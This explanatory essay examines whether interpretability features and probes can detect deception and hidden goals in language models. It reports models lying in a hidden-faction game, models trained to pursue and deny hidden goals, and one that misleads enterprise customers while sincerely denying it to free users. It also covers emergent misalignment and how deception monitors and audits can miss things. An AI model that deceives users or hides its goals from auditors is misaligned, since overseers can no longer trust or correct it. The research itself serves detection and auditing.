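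*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) distinguishes between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying, but does not define these terms. On a plain reading, a model knows about lies if it represents the concept well enough to use it, for example to follow a plot in which one character fools another. It is capable of lying if, in some circumstances, it would assert something it represents as false. It actually lies when it does this in a particular reply. Deception also requires an attempt to mislead. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to accomplish some outcome.

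The texts that activate Claude 3 Sonnet's features are good evidence that the model represented the concept of lying. In the scratchpad experiment, artificially activating the secrecy feature made Claude plan to lie. This is some evidence that it could deceive, though a model may never do unprompted what it does when a feature is artificially activated. Evidence that it actually lied would have to come from comparing the features' activity, without intervention, in replies where the model lies and replies where it doesn't. Templeton and colleagues published one case study of this kind, which used a single prompt.

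### One feature in five situations

Suppose a dictionary has a feature labelled "deception", and the label fits the texts that activate it. The table lists five situations in which an inspector might check the feature.

| Situation | Is deception a topic of the conversation? | Does the model represent its own statement as false? | Is the model trying to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It summarises a novel about a liar | Yes | No | No |
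| It answers a user who is lying, and notices | Yes | No | No |
| It explains why it will not lie | Yes | No | No |
| It repeats a myth that it takes for true | No | No | No |
| It says its work is finished while representing it as unfinished, so that the user will stop checking | No | Yes | Yes |

A feature that responds only to the topic of deception would be active in the three harmless conversations about it but not during the lie, while one that responds only to the model's own lying would be active just during the lie. The scratchpad experiment suggests that Claude's secrecy feature relates to both stories and Claude's own conduct. A deception feature like that would be active in every situation except the honest mistake, so an inspector could not tell from its activity whether Claude was lying or discussing a novel.

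The place in the conversation where a deception feature is active gives limited evidence of whether Claude is deceiving the user. If the feature is active only on the user's words, it probably reflects the user's story. But activity on Claude's own words doesn't establish that Claude is deceiving the user, because Claude may be saying that the story doesn't add up or writing a liar's false sentences for a novel.

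Even a perfect deception detector would miss honest mistakes. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that gets a recent event wrong because its training data ended too early, and they would not expect a detector to flag the error. An inactive deception feature is therefore no evidence that a reply is true.

Templeton and colleagues found a case similar to that of a model explaining why it will not lie. When they asked Claude questions such as "How do you feel?", the active features included one for AI becoming self-aware and threatening humanity, and another for people saying they are fine without meaning it. They warned against concluding that Claude had dangerous ambitions and was hiding its feelings, because Claude might use a feature about harmful AI to explain that its training made it harmless. The "I'm fine" feature also has an ordinary explanation, since people often answer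 "How are you doing?" that way.

### The word Claude said it had forgotten

In Templeton and colleagues' case study of deception, Claude claimed to have forgotten a word that was still in the conversation it was reading. The prompt reliably produced a false answer.

The example texts for the conflict feature active just before the answer include a man in "a terrible quandary" and a forum user who feels conflicted about arbitration clauses. The researchers mention no deception feature among the active ones, although their dictionaries contained several. When they clamped the conflict feature to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

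It isn't clear that the original answer was a lie. The steered answers show that Claude had the information it needed to answer correctly, but not that it represented "I have forgotten" as false when it wrote it. People who say "forget I mentioned it" usually want the other person to drop the subject, and "forgotten" is a polite way of agreeing. Claude may have taken the request that way. It may also have been playing along, or just complying, as it does with most instructions. Templeton and colleagues put the example under a heading about detecting deception, but in the text they call the answers "untruthful", which is easier to defend.

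The conflict feature may have been active because Claude was torn between pleasing the user and telling the truth, or because the feature responds to any awkward request. Researchers could test this by asking Claude for something awkward but possible, such as never mentioning the word again, and checking whether the feature is just as active when Claude truthfully agrees. Templeton and colleagues reported no such comparison. Steering doesn't show which explanation is right either, because speakers who sound torn often go on to admit what the trouble is, and Claude may have learned that pattern from its training text.

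A single prompt can show that a readable feature nobody had predicted was active when Claude gave a false answer, and that turning up the feature changed the answer. An inspector would also need to know how often this conflict feature is active when Claude lies and when it is honest. It could be active in many honest answers, since people often bring their dilemmas to a chatbot.

### When deception is rare

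If a model rarely deceives anyone, most of a monitor's alarms can be false. Suppose that 1 reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and that a monitor catches 90% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In a million replies, it would catch 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, would be real.

In general,

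$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,q}$$

where p is the share of replies that are deceptive, r is the share of those that the monitor catches, and q is the share of honest replies that set it off. With p this small, q matters far more than r. A monitor that caught every deceptive reply would raise the share of real alarms only to 1.0%, but one with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would raise it to 47%.

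One could not tell from the total number of alarms whether the model ever deceives people. A completely honest model would set off about 10,000 alarms in a million replies, only 89 fewer than the occasionally deceptive one, and the count typically varies by about 100 by chance.

The monitor could still be a useful first filter, because the 10,089 replies it flagged would include 90 of the 100 deceptive ones, and someone could check the flagged replies more carefully. Its alarms would also be more reliable if deception were more common. For example, 48% of them would be real if 1 reply in 100 were deceptive. But the careful check would have to distinguish a lie from an honest reply about lying, which the deception feature was supposed to do.

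### Labelled features during a game of lying

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) checked whether features labeled as related to deception are active while a model lies. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to hidden factions. The model reads an invented record of five rounds and learns that it is the "Fascist Leader" and will win immediately if the other players elect it president. In the sixth round, they demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but according to the prompt, nobody enforces them.

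All 38 models tested lied at least once. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and the rate of lying varied. Grok 3, for example, lied in only 2 of 10 trials. The prompt opened with an instruction to play ruthlessly to win, so the game can't show how often models lie without encouragement. But it provides many clearly false statements, along with the text that shows the model they are false.

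The researchers then examined such lies with a public dictionary for one of Google's Gemma models, whose features a language model had labelled. Most of the lies did not activate the features for "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", falsehoods in political speech or misinformation in the news. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

They also steered Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 hand-picked features, in a version of the game about snails and slugs. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas, but turning a deception-related feature all the way down did not stop it from lying about its team, though it sometimes changed the wording of the lie.

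There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's coherence. Raising a feature for linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Raising one for people falling for trickery made the model lie in response to prompts where it otherwise told the truth. The trickery feature can cause lying, but other lies don't seem to need it. Anthropic's upward steering of the secrecy feature had not shown whether lying depends on that feature.

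DeLeeuw and colleagues had no computing budget and call their findings preliminary. They give no activation rates, and better labels or a better dictionary might change the result. Still, the result is unsurprising if the features respond to deception as a topic, because a player who says "I am a Liberal" is talking about politics rather than deception.

The same researchers found a clearer pattern in unlabelled features across 149 insider trading scenarios, and took this as a sign that features can be used to identify unethical behavior in the aggregate. But they compared replies that made the trade with replies that refused, and the features that differed most concerned securities regulation, financial transactions and quantities in structured data. Those differences could simply reflect that only one group of replies contains trades.

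### Probes trained on lies

Probes fitted to examples of lying have done better than labelled features, at least on some kinds of lie. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on paired instructions to detect the intent to lie rather than false statements. In one test scenario, a model played a stock trader that could act on an illegal tip and then lie about it to its boss. In another method, they asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, filled in the answer "No", and applied a probe to the resulting activations. This separated deceptive responses from controls almost perfectly, as Moustafa, Feser and Mai recount in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026).

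According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), later tests found that the instruction-pair probes often flag harmless story-writing and role-play as deceptive, and may be detecting something broader, such as the difference between creative and factual writing. Fitting a probe to lies therefore doesn't guarantee that it can tell lies from fiction.

Moustafa and colleagues tested whether probes trained on one set of lies can detect others. They fitted probes to labelled honest and deceptive answers, then applied them to four kinds of lie told by Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. The table gives AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance. The first column of scores is for logistic regression on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. The second is for a probe fitted to half of the same test set, using activations after a follow-up question.

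| Kind of lie | Probe trained on other examples | Probe trained on this kind |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim about itself, such as being human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| A deliberately wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

A score of 0.13 is much worse than guessing and means that the probe usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. The contrast with the last column suggests that the activations contain information about each kind of lie, in a form that differs from one kind to the next. However, the probes in that column may have picked up peculiarities of each test set, and Moustafa and colleagues call those scores optimistic. In a separate comparison on Gemma 2 27B, features from a sparse autoencoder worked about as well as the raw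 activations, so splitting activations into features did not remove the difficulty.

Different kinds of deception may have nothing in common inside a model. Smith and colleagues compare a deceptive model to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece unblocks another. The program may find each attack by searching through moves, without representing the concept of a discovered attack. The researchers think a language model is unlikely to work in exactly this way, but they expect simpler kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms. A dictionary with one well-labelled deception feature could then miss most of these mechanisms.

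### Why researchers struggle to label a lie

Scores for deception detectors are reliable only if the test examples are labelled correctly, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty.

Deceptive behavior can be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without planning to, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum. Sleeper agents may be too, which is another reason to doubt that Anthropic's probes would work on a model that plans to deceive. One way to tell reflex from strategy is to change what the victim seems to believe and see whether the behavior changes too.

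Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is deceiving anyone. In one widely used honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer, but it also described its ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would most likely write such prompts, AI safety researchers were among its most common guesses. If Gemini took the prompt as a request for fiction, its answer wasn't a lie to anyone. The Secret Agenda game has the same weakness, because bluffing is part of the game.

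A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They don't think Gemini was merely obeying, because it did not persist in the same way when told to pretend. "I am Qwen" may be closer to an honest mistake in this case. The same false sentence could be fiction, error or deception, so researchers have to know what the model believes before they can test a lie detector.

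### Knowing falsehoods in 2026

Labelling is easier if one ignores intent and looks only for statements the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues considered this approach promising, though it still requires knowing the model's beliefs and misses cases where true statements mislead people. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) used it on a large scale.

The dataset contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which include a knowing falsehood. In most training examples, the assistant contradicts a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation, so the label doesn't depend on which model is speaking. Many transcripts end with a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?", and they cover every combination of honest and false answers to the original question and the follow-up. This should make it harder for a probe to rely only on whether the conversation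 already contains a false statement.

The researchers trained several kinds of probe, including a small transformer that reads six of the model's layers across all the tokens of the last exchange. To test a reply, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". This corrects for any tendency of the probe to score a whole context high or low, for instance because the context is about crime.

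Their hardest test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. In one comparison, two versions denied having the same goal, but only one was lying. With the models' written reasoning removed, nothing in the text distinguished the two sets of replies, but the transformer probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 99.5%. It caught 94% of the lies and falsely flagged 3% of the honest denials. This is much better evidence than anything from 2024 that a model's activations can reveal when it is lying, rather than when it is processing text about lying.

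The results varied more across all eight versions. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five versions. It was 81% and 83% for two that concerned gender, and 63% for one trained to underperform at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the mathematics model did not represent itself as having the goal when they asked, because the AUROC rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior.

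A much simpler method that uses only the model's output probabilities also did about as well as the probe. The researchers asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. Its median AUROC over the eight versions was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the transformer probe. The probes had a clearer advantage in simulated office and programming tasks where an agent secretly pursued a second task. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the secret task began than a language model that read the agent's actions did.

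These detectors are very different from a feature that someone can label and look up. The transformer probe gives one score and doesn't list the concepts that produced it. Most of its alarms could also be false when lies are rare. If 1 denial in 10,000 were a lie, and a probe caught 94% of lies and falsely flagged 3% of honest denials, only about 1 in 320 of its alarms would be correct. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

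When the prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer, one of the eight versions steered questions about computer chips toward renting from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and denied doing so. With free users it behaved like the original model. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona with free users, one that in some sense believes it has no hidden goal. If so, an auditor who questioned the model as a free user could get a sincere denial even though the model was misleading enterprise customers.

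## Whether a feature can show a goal

An inspector who catches a model lying about its goal still doesn't know what the goal is. To find out from the model's internals, the inspector would have to recognise the goal among its active features. This is difficult because most features with clear labels stand for a single concept, and a goal involves several.

### Concept, proposition and attitude

A goal needs a proposition, meaning something that can be true or false, to specify the outcome. "The assistant gains power" is a proposition, while power is only a concept. A goal also needs the right attitude to the proposition, because a model can represent many outcomes that it only describes or tries to prevent. Wanting the assistant to gain power is a different attitude from fearing, expecting or forbidding it.

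Suppose a model is working on a company's servers, and an inspector sees a "power" feature and an "assistant" feature active on the same words. The model may be about to give itself extra permissions because they could be useful later. It may be warning the user that a script would give an automated assistant too much control. Or it may be applying its developers' rule against taking access it doesn't need. The model has to represent both an assistant and power in each case, so both features could be active whether it is breaking the rule or obeying it.

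The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough to know its goals. For example, a system in which the concepts of killing and of people are both active might be representing an order to kill people or a rule against it. Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, because a system may represent that lenders often refuse loans to some group as something it believes or as a goal it has. Chalmers thinks the Claude 3 Sonnet work is potentially an impressive example of finding the concepts a system uses, but that AI safety needs a way to find its attitudes to propositions.

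One can accept this distinction without deciding whether AI systems have minds. Chalmers uses the example of a thermostat, which represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70 in a sense that doesn't require a mind.

A dictionary might contain features for some whole propositions. Chalmers gives the example of the unsafe-code feature, which may represent that a piece of code is unsafe. But he rules out a separate feature for every proposition, because there would be too many. A thousand agents, a hundred actions and a thousand things to act on can form 100 million simple propositions, about eight times the number of live features in Anthropic's largest dictionary.

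A model must therefore represent most propositions by combining concepts, and a list of active features can fail to show how they are combined. Dictionary learning describes an activation as a sum of features, in which order doesn't matter. If every feature stood for a single concept, "the assistant controls the user" and "the user controls the assistant" could both be described as assistant + control + user. The model presumably represents who controls whom, but an inspector would have to find out how.

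Chalmers cites a partial solution by Feng and colleagues (2024), who worked with descriptions of small invented worlds. They trained one probe to detect names and another to detect countries, then used a third to match each name to its country. Together, the probes could recover a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers suggests that researchers might combine this method with sparse autoencoders, but thinks much work remains. The method recovers only what the model represents as true in the invented world, so it wouldn't distinguish a goal from a belief.

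Some features represent both an attitude and its object, but the attitude may belong to someone in the text. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the sentence "I want to be alone right now", spoken by a man named John, and asked how John feels. The two features that contributed most to Claude answering "sad" instead of "happy" were one for people who need or want to be alone and one for sadness. The first comes close to what an inspector needs because it specifies both the desire and what is desired. But John is the one who wants to be alone, and a feature for wanting power could likewise be active without the model wanting power.

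Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from standing attitudes, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which a person still holds while asleep. A neural network would encode active attitudes in its activations and standing attitudes in its weights. Dictionary learning analyses only activations, so it can reveal a standing goal only when the goal is active.

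### Reading a goal from what a feature does

Someone who hopes to read goals from features could reply that the inspector should look at what the features do as well as at their labels. According to Chalmers, theories of what mental states represent mostly rely on two kinds of principle. Under information principles, a state represents what it correlates with in the relevant conditions. Under use principles, what it represents depends on the processing and behavior it leads to. Researchers rely on information when they label a feature from the texts that activate it, and on use when they steer it.

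A classic use principle is that, roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring it about if the system's beliefs were true. On this view, an inspector could identify an attitude from how features drive a model's later steps, even if no feature is labelled "wanting". In the server example, suppressing the "power" feature might make a power-seeking model take fewer permissions. It might make a rule-following model take more permissions, because that model would no longer detect that the rule applied.

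Attribution can trace such effects. In the Kobe Bryant example, it identified features for the player, the state and the idea of a capital as steps toward the answer "Sacramento". To check whether it had merely picked out anything connected with Bryant, Templeton and colleagues changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers features had the largest effects on the new answer, "Boston", followed by features for rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features, which had mattered for the capital, had little effect. Attribution can therefore show that a concept matters to one answer and not to another about the same person.

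However, getting from a player to a state and then to its capital requires only facts. Templeton and colleagues thought a satisfactory analysis of features for treachery or biding time would probably need a comparable chain, but they did not publish one.

Anthropic researchers took up this work the following year in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder, whose 30 million features stand in for the neurons in all of the model's layers. For a given prompt, they graphed the active features and their effects on one another, then tested the graph as a hypothesis by changing features in the original model. For example, Haiku normally gives Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, but when they replaced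 its Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento.

One of these circuits comes close to showing an aim. Haiku was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and mentioned a carrot but no rabbit. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Haiku began the second line, which it then ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Haiku wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". Steering these features changed the last word only when done at the line break, where Haiku seemed to be making the plan.

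Nobody had planted this plan, and the researchers had expected Haiku to choose its rhyme only at the end of the line. They could tell that Haiku was aiming for the word from where the feature was active and what happened when they suppressed it, but not from a label such as "rabbit" alone. This supports the idea that features can reveal an intended outcome, although the plan lasted for only one line and the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

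In another case, the circuit didn't reveal the model's motive. A user asked Haiku for five times the cosine of 23,423 and said they had worked out the answer by hand as 4. Haiku can't directly compute that cosine. The graph showed it working backward from the user's answer and choosing 0.8 for the cosine, because 0.8 × 5 = 4. But the graph didn't show why Haiku relied on the user's answer, so it couldn't establish whether Haiku was trying to please the user. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features related to sycophancy or to using hints might be involved, but their method doesn't trace how a model selects the earlier words it draws on.

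### Questions to Claude about itself

Templeton and colleagues came closest to asking Claude 3 Sonnet about its aims in a small experiment on how it describes itself. They asked it what it is like to be Claude, what is going on in its head, how it is doing and how it feels. They then selected the features that were most active across these four questions but not on a question about the weather.

The list had 12 of these features, all from the smallest dictionary. It included features for AI escaping human control, insincere "I'm fine" answers, entrapment, ghosts and souls, characters who realise they are fictional, and employees doing a service job.

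The list also includes a feature for statements that machines lack consciousness, emotions or moral agency, and another for negation. Both fit the innocent explanation that Claude was describing itself as harmless, but a list of active features doesn't show what the negation applies to or who controls whom.

The feature for AI escaping human control is very close to a proposition, so the main thing missing is Claude's attitude to that proposition. Templeton and colleagues warned against inferring malicious goals from the feature and said it was unclear how the model uses the features on the list. They thought the results suggested that Claude's representation of its assistant persona draws on common stories about AI and is heavily anthropomorphised.

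"Scaling Monosemanticity" did steer a related feature, which responds to assistants and other speakers in dialogues. With the feature set to −2 times its maximum activation, Claude answered "Who are you?" by saying it was a person who was there to help. The feature probably helps Claude maintain the character of an AI assistant, but this experiment doesn't show what the character is trying to achieve.

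None of the four questions was about Claude's goals, a topic Templeton and colleagues left to future research. Asking Claude about its goals would still mainly show which features are active while it describes them, and other features might be active while it pursues them.

### A model with a planted goal

A more direct test is to give a model a hidden goal and check whether its features reveal the goal. Sam Marks and colleagues trained such a model in 2025. Its goal concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to Lindsey and colleagues' summary, the model's training text included fictional material about an Oxford study that described biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes.

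Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases that it had only read about. For example, the fictional material said that reward models prefer poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and the model added such verses more often as training went on. It also became more likely to exploit new biases described in a prompt. This suggests that the model had a general aim of pleasing reward models, since separate habits would not have extended to new cases.

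Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using text that included the fictional material but no conversations with an assistant. In this text, one feature was active almost only at mentions of the Oxford study or the biases. But when they formatted 100 short questions and statements as conversations with an assistant, the feature was active in all of them, whatever the subject. Without that formatting, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Five other features that seemed related to the biases were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and at most 3% of the unformatted texts.

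A feature this widespread would probably also be active on a question about the weather. Templeton and colleagues discarded features that responded to the weather question, which would then have removed the best clue to this model's goal. Their filter was useful for finding what is distinctive about Claude's answers to questions about itself, but a goal that affects every conversation isn't distinctive to those answers.

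The researchers next suppressed the features related to reward-model biases in three conversations. In one, a user had asked about law schools, and the model ended its list by telling the user either to call 911 to report crimes or to vote.

| Behavior | Did researchers train it directly? | Normal result | Result with the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | No | About 48% probability | About 12% probability |
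| Telling the user to call 911 | No | 42% of 50 answers | 6% of 50 answers |
| Telling the user to vote | Yes | 56% of 50 answers | 0% of 50 answers |
| Naming the best soup ingredient | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The direction of these changes is evidence about the model's attitude toward reward models' biases. Suppressing the features made biased answers rarer in the model that Marks and colleagues trained, so the features were promoting the behavior. A model trained to avoid exploiting reward models might also have a feature for their biases active in every conversation, but suppressing that feature would probably make biased answers more common.

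The text that activates the main feature also helps explain the behavior. When the model suggests chocolate for soup, a feature for the Oxford study is involved. This makes it more likely that the model is drawing on what it had read about reward models than that it believes users like chocolate and wants to please them. Here, the information in the feature and the model's use of it support the same interpretation.

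Even so, the goal doesn't explain everything the model did. Most of the influence toward mentioning chocolate came from pathways that didn't involve the bias features, including some that started from features for herbs and other aromatics. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that training had also given the model a strong habit of mentioning chocolate whenever recipes came up.

This is the best evidence that features can reveal a goal, but the researchers had important advantages. Marks and colleagues had planted the goal, and Lindsey and colleagues knew what it was. The goal also came from an unusually distinctive fictional study, which was in the transcoder's training text and made the main feature easy to label. The texts that most activated the other five features were harder to interpret. If a model had picked up a goal that no document describes, all of the relevant features might be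 as hard to interpret as those five.

Testing whether features can reveal an unknown goal would require an auditing game, in which investigators try to uncover the goal without being told what it is. The Anthropic alignment blog describes a separate replication of this model, which standard questioning from the outside could not expose. The researchers found a relevant feature but did not run an auditing game, and they said they were unsure whether finding the feature would have helped. A test should also compare features with simpler tools, such as semantic search.

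Lindsey and colleagues suggest that auditors could find a model's most ingrained characteristics by looking for features that are active in all of its conversations with users. An auditor could do this without guessing the goal in advance. However, many such features would probably reflect something ordinary, such as being an assistant or answering politely, and the auditor would have to steer them to see which ones serve a goal. Lindsey and colleagues are optimistic about using their methods in safety audits but warn against exaggerating how ready the methods are.

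### Persona features

One question Templeton and colleagues left open was whether features could detect when further training makes a model more likely to misbehave. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that features could do so in at least one setting. They studied models that began to give malicious answers in other fields after being fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow field. For example, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user then asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

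Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's original training data. They gave the same 44 prompts to the original model and the misaligned ones, and picked the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most in the misaligned models. They then steered each feature and measured how much this changed the share of malicious answers, limiting the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. They found ten features that could make the original model misbehave and make the misaligned models behave better.

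Wang and colleagues called the most effective feature the "toxic persona" feature. It responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones in every field they examined. Many of the other features related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. The researchers think that GPT-4o had learned various characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthened those who would give it. Those characters also do other bad things, which would explain why the misbehavior spread.

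The persona features help explain why a model misbehaves, which researchers could not have learned just by counting bad answers, but they don't show that the model has a goal. Steering the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o sound like a comically evil character and recommend more illegal acts, but it did not produce more factual errors. This shows how the character behaves without identifying an outcome it is trying to bring about. The sarcasm features make it even less clear what the character wants, because someone who gives terrible advice as a joke doesn't necessarily want anyone to follow it.

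The toxic persona feature also worked as an early warning. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Models began to fail that test only when at least 25% of the health advice examples, or 75% of the code examples, were bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored 0% on the misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

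The researchers trained the models only on narrow bad answers and had not directly trained them to show broad malice. But they already knew what misbehavior they wanted to explain, and they had prompts that reliably produced it. Wang and colleagues call this a relatively straightforward auditing task. They could also compare the fine-tuned models with the original, and because the fine-tuning had been brief and narrow, misalignment was likely to be one of the most prominent changes.

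Wang and colleagues partly tested whether the method needed prompts that revealed the misbehavior. When they ranked features using only the training examples, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An auditor who read those 100 labels might well have become suspicious. But they did not know how well an auditor could identify which features cause harm without already having a test for the harm.

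Another worry is that features found by comparing a normal model with a misaligned one may describe the misbehavior without having caused it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tries to address this by identifying persona directions before anyone has trained a misaligned model, and by comparing their results with those of matched random directions. Wang and colleagues' dictionary also predates the bad training, but they chose its ten features by looking at models that were already misaligned. Their steering results are good evidence that those features can control the behavior. Comparing the features with random directions is still useful, because testing 1,000 candidates will probably turn up a few with large effects by chance.

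### Two cases from 2026

OpenAI's result seems to hold for other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar comparison to four open-weight models. Training on misaligned data strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of such answers.

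They also looked for the origin of these features by searching a million web documents from a public training collection for texts connected with those that had caused the misbehavior. They found recurring stories about villains, domination, and AI or other agents that do harm. As in the OpenAI study, the researchers knew which misbehavior they were looking for and had produced it through narrow training. They did not plant a particular goal.

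The stories make the features easier to interpret, but they raise the same ambiguity as Claude 3 Sonnet's treacherous-turn feature, which also responds to stories about people who betray others. Steering with such features changed the models' own conduct, so the features aren't just a record of what the models have read. Still, a model that has learned to act like a villain might seek domination in one conversation and give reckless medical advice in the next. An inspector could predict that it will cause harm without being able to name an outcome it pursues in both conversations.

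*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, investigated why language models sometimes appear to have emotional reactions. The researchers studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, without first training it to misbehave. They found internal representations of emotion concepts and examined what these might mean for behavior relevant to alignment. They were looking for emotions from the start but had not deliberately trained them into the model. A comment from Stanford's Luo Lab suggests that "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" could be useful for language models.

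Chalmers's list of attitudes includes fear and hope, but a representation of fear, like a deception feature, might reflect only the user's words or a story. Even if the model is acting as a frightened assistant would, an inspector would need to find out what the fear is about, because the same representation might be active whether the model is avoiding being shut down or avoiding harming a patient.

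## What it shows when no warning feature is active

As an invented example, suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. She scans it with a feature dictionary that would reveal such a goal 30% of the time and never gives a false alarm, and she finds no active warning feature. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have a hidden goal, and the scan would miss 70 of them. The 900 harmless models would all pass too, so 70 of the 970 models that pass, or about 7%, would have a hidden goal. The clean scan therefore lowers the probability only from 10% to about 7%, although an alarm would have proved that the goal was there.

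In general,

$$\text{chance of a hidden goal after a clean scan} = \frac{p\,(1-r)}{p\,(1-r) + (1-p)}$$

where p is the probability before the scan and r is the chance that the scan reveals a goal that is there. False alarms, which matter so much when a monitor flags something, hardly matter here. Even if 1% of harmless models set one off, the answer would still be about 7%. Almost everything depends on r. If r were 95%, the remaining probability would be 0.6%, and if it were 99%, about 0.1%.

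A scan reveals a goal only if the dictionary has a feature for it, someone has recognised that feature as a warning, and the feature is active during the scan. If the chances of these were 60%, 70% and 70%, r, the chance that a scan reveals the goal, would be about 29%. Scanning the model on more prompts raises only the third chance. If the dictionary has no feature for the goal, more scans will not reveal it. With these figures, the probability of a hidden goal could not fall below about 6%, however many scans were clean.

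### Which concepts get a feature

Templeton and colleagues checked how often their dictionaries had features for some ordinary concepts. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features most active on the last token, and had Claude write an explanation of each. A person then judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept or part of it. Claude could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features in the largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs.

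"Scaling Monosemanticity" studied chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in more detail, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group, and compared which concepts had features with how often their names appeared in text like the dictionary's training data. Elements mentioned often almost always had a feature, while those mentioned rarely did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, which had 12 million live features, this was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens to have the same chance, the dictionary would need roughly a billion live features, about 80 times as many.

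Public text often describes betrayal and ambition, so a large dictionary will probably have general features for them. People had also written about the planted goal of pleasing reward models. But a specific goal that nobody has written about might have a frequency close to zero in any collection of documents, so by the same rule the dictionary may have no feature for it.

Templeton and colleagues add that a reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own, because several features can specify it together. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City. An inspector could miss a harmful concept represented this way, because they would have to notice that several harmless labels together describe something harmful.

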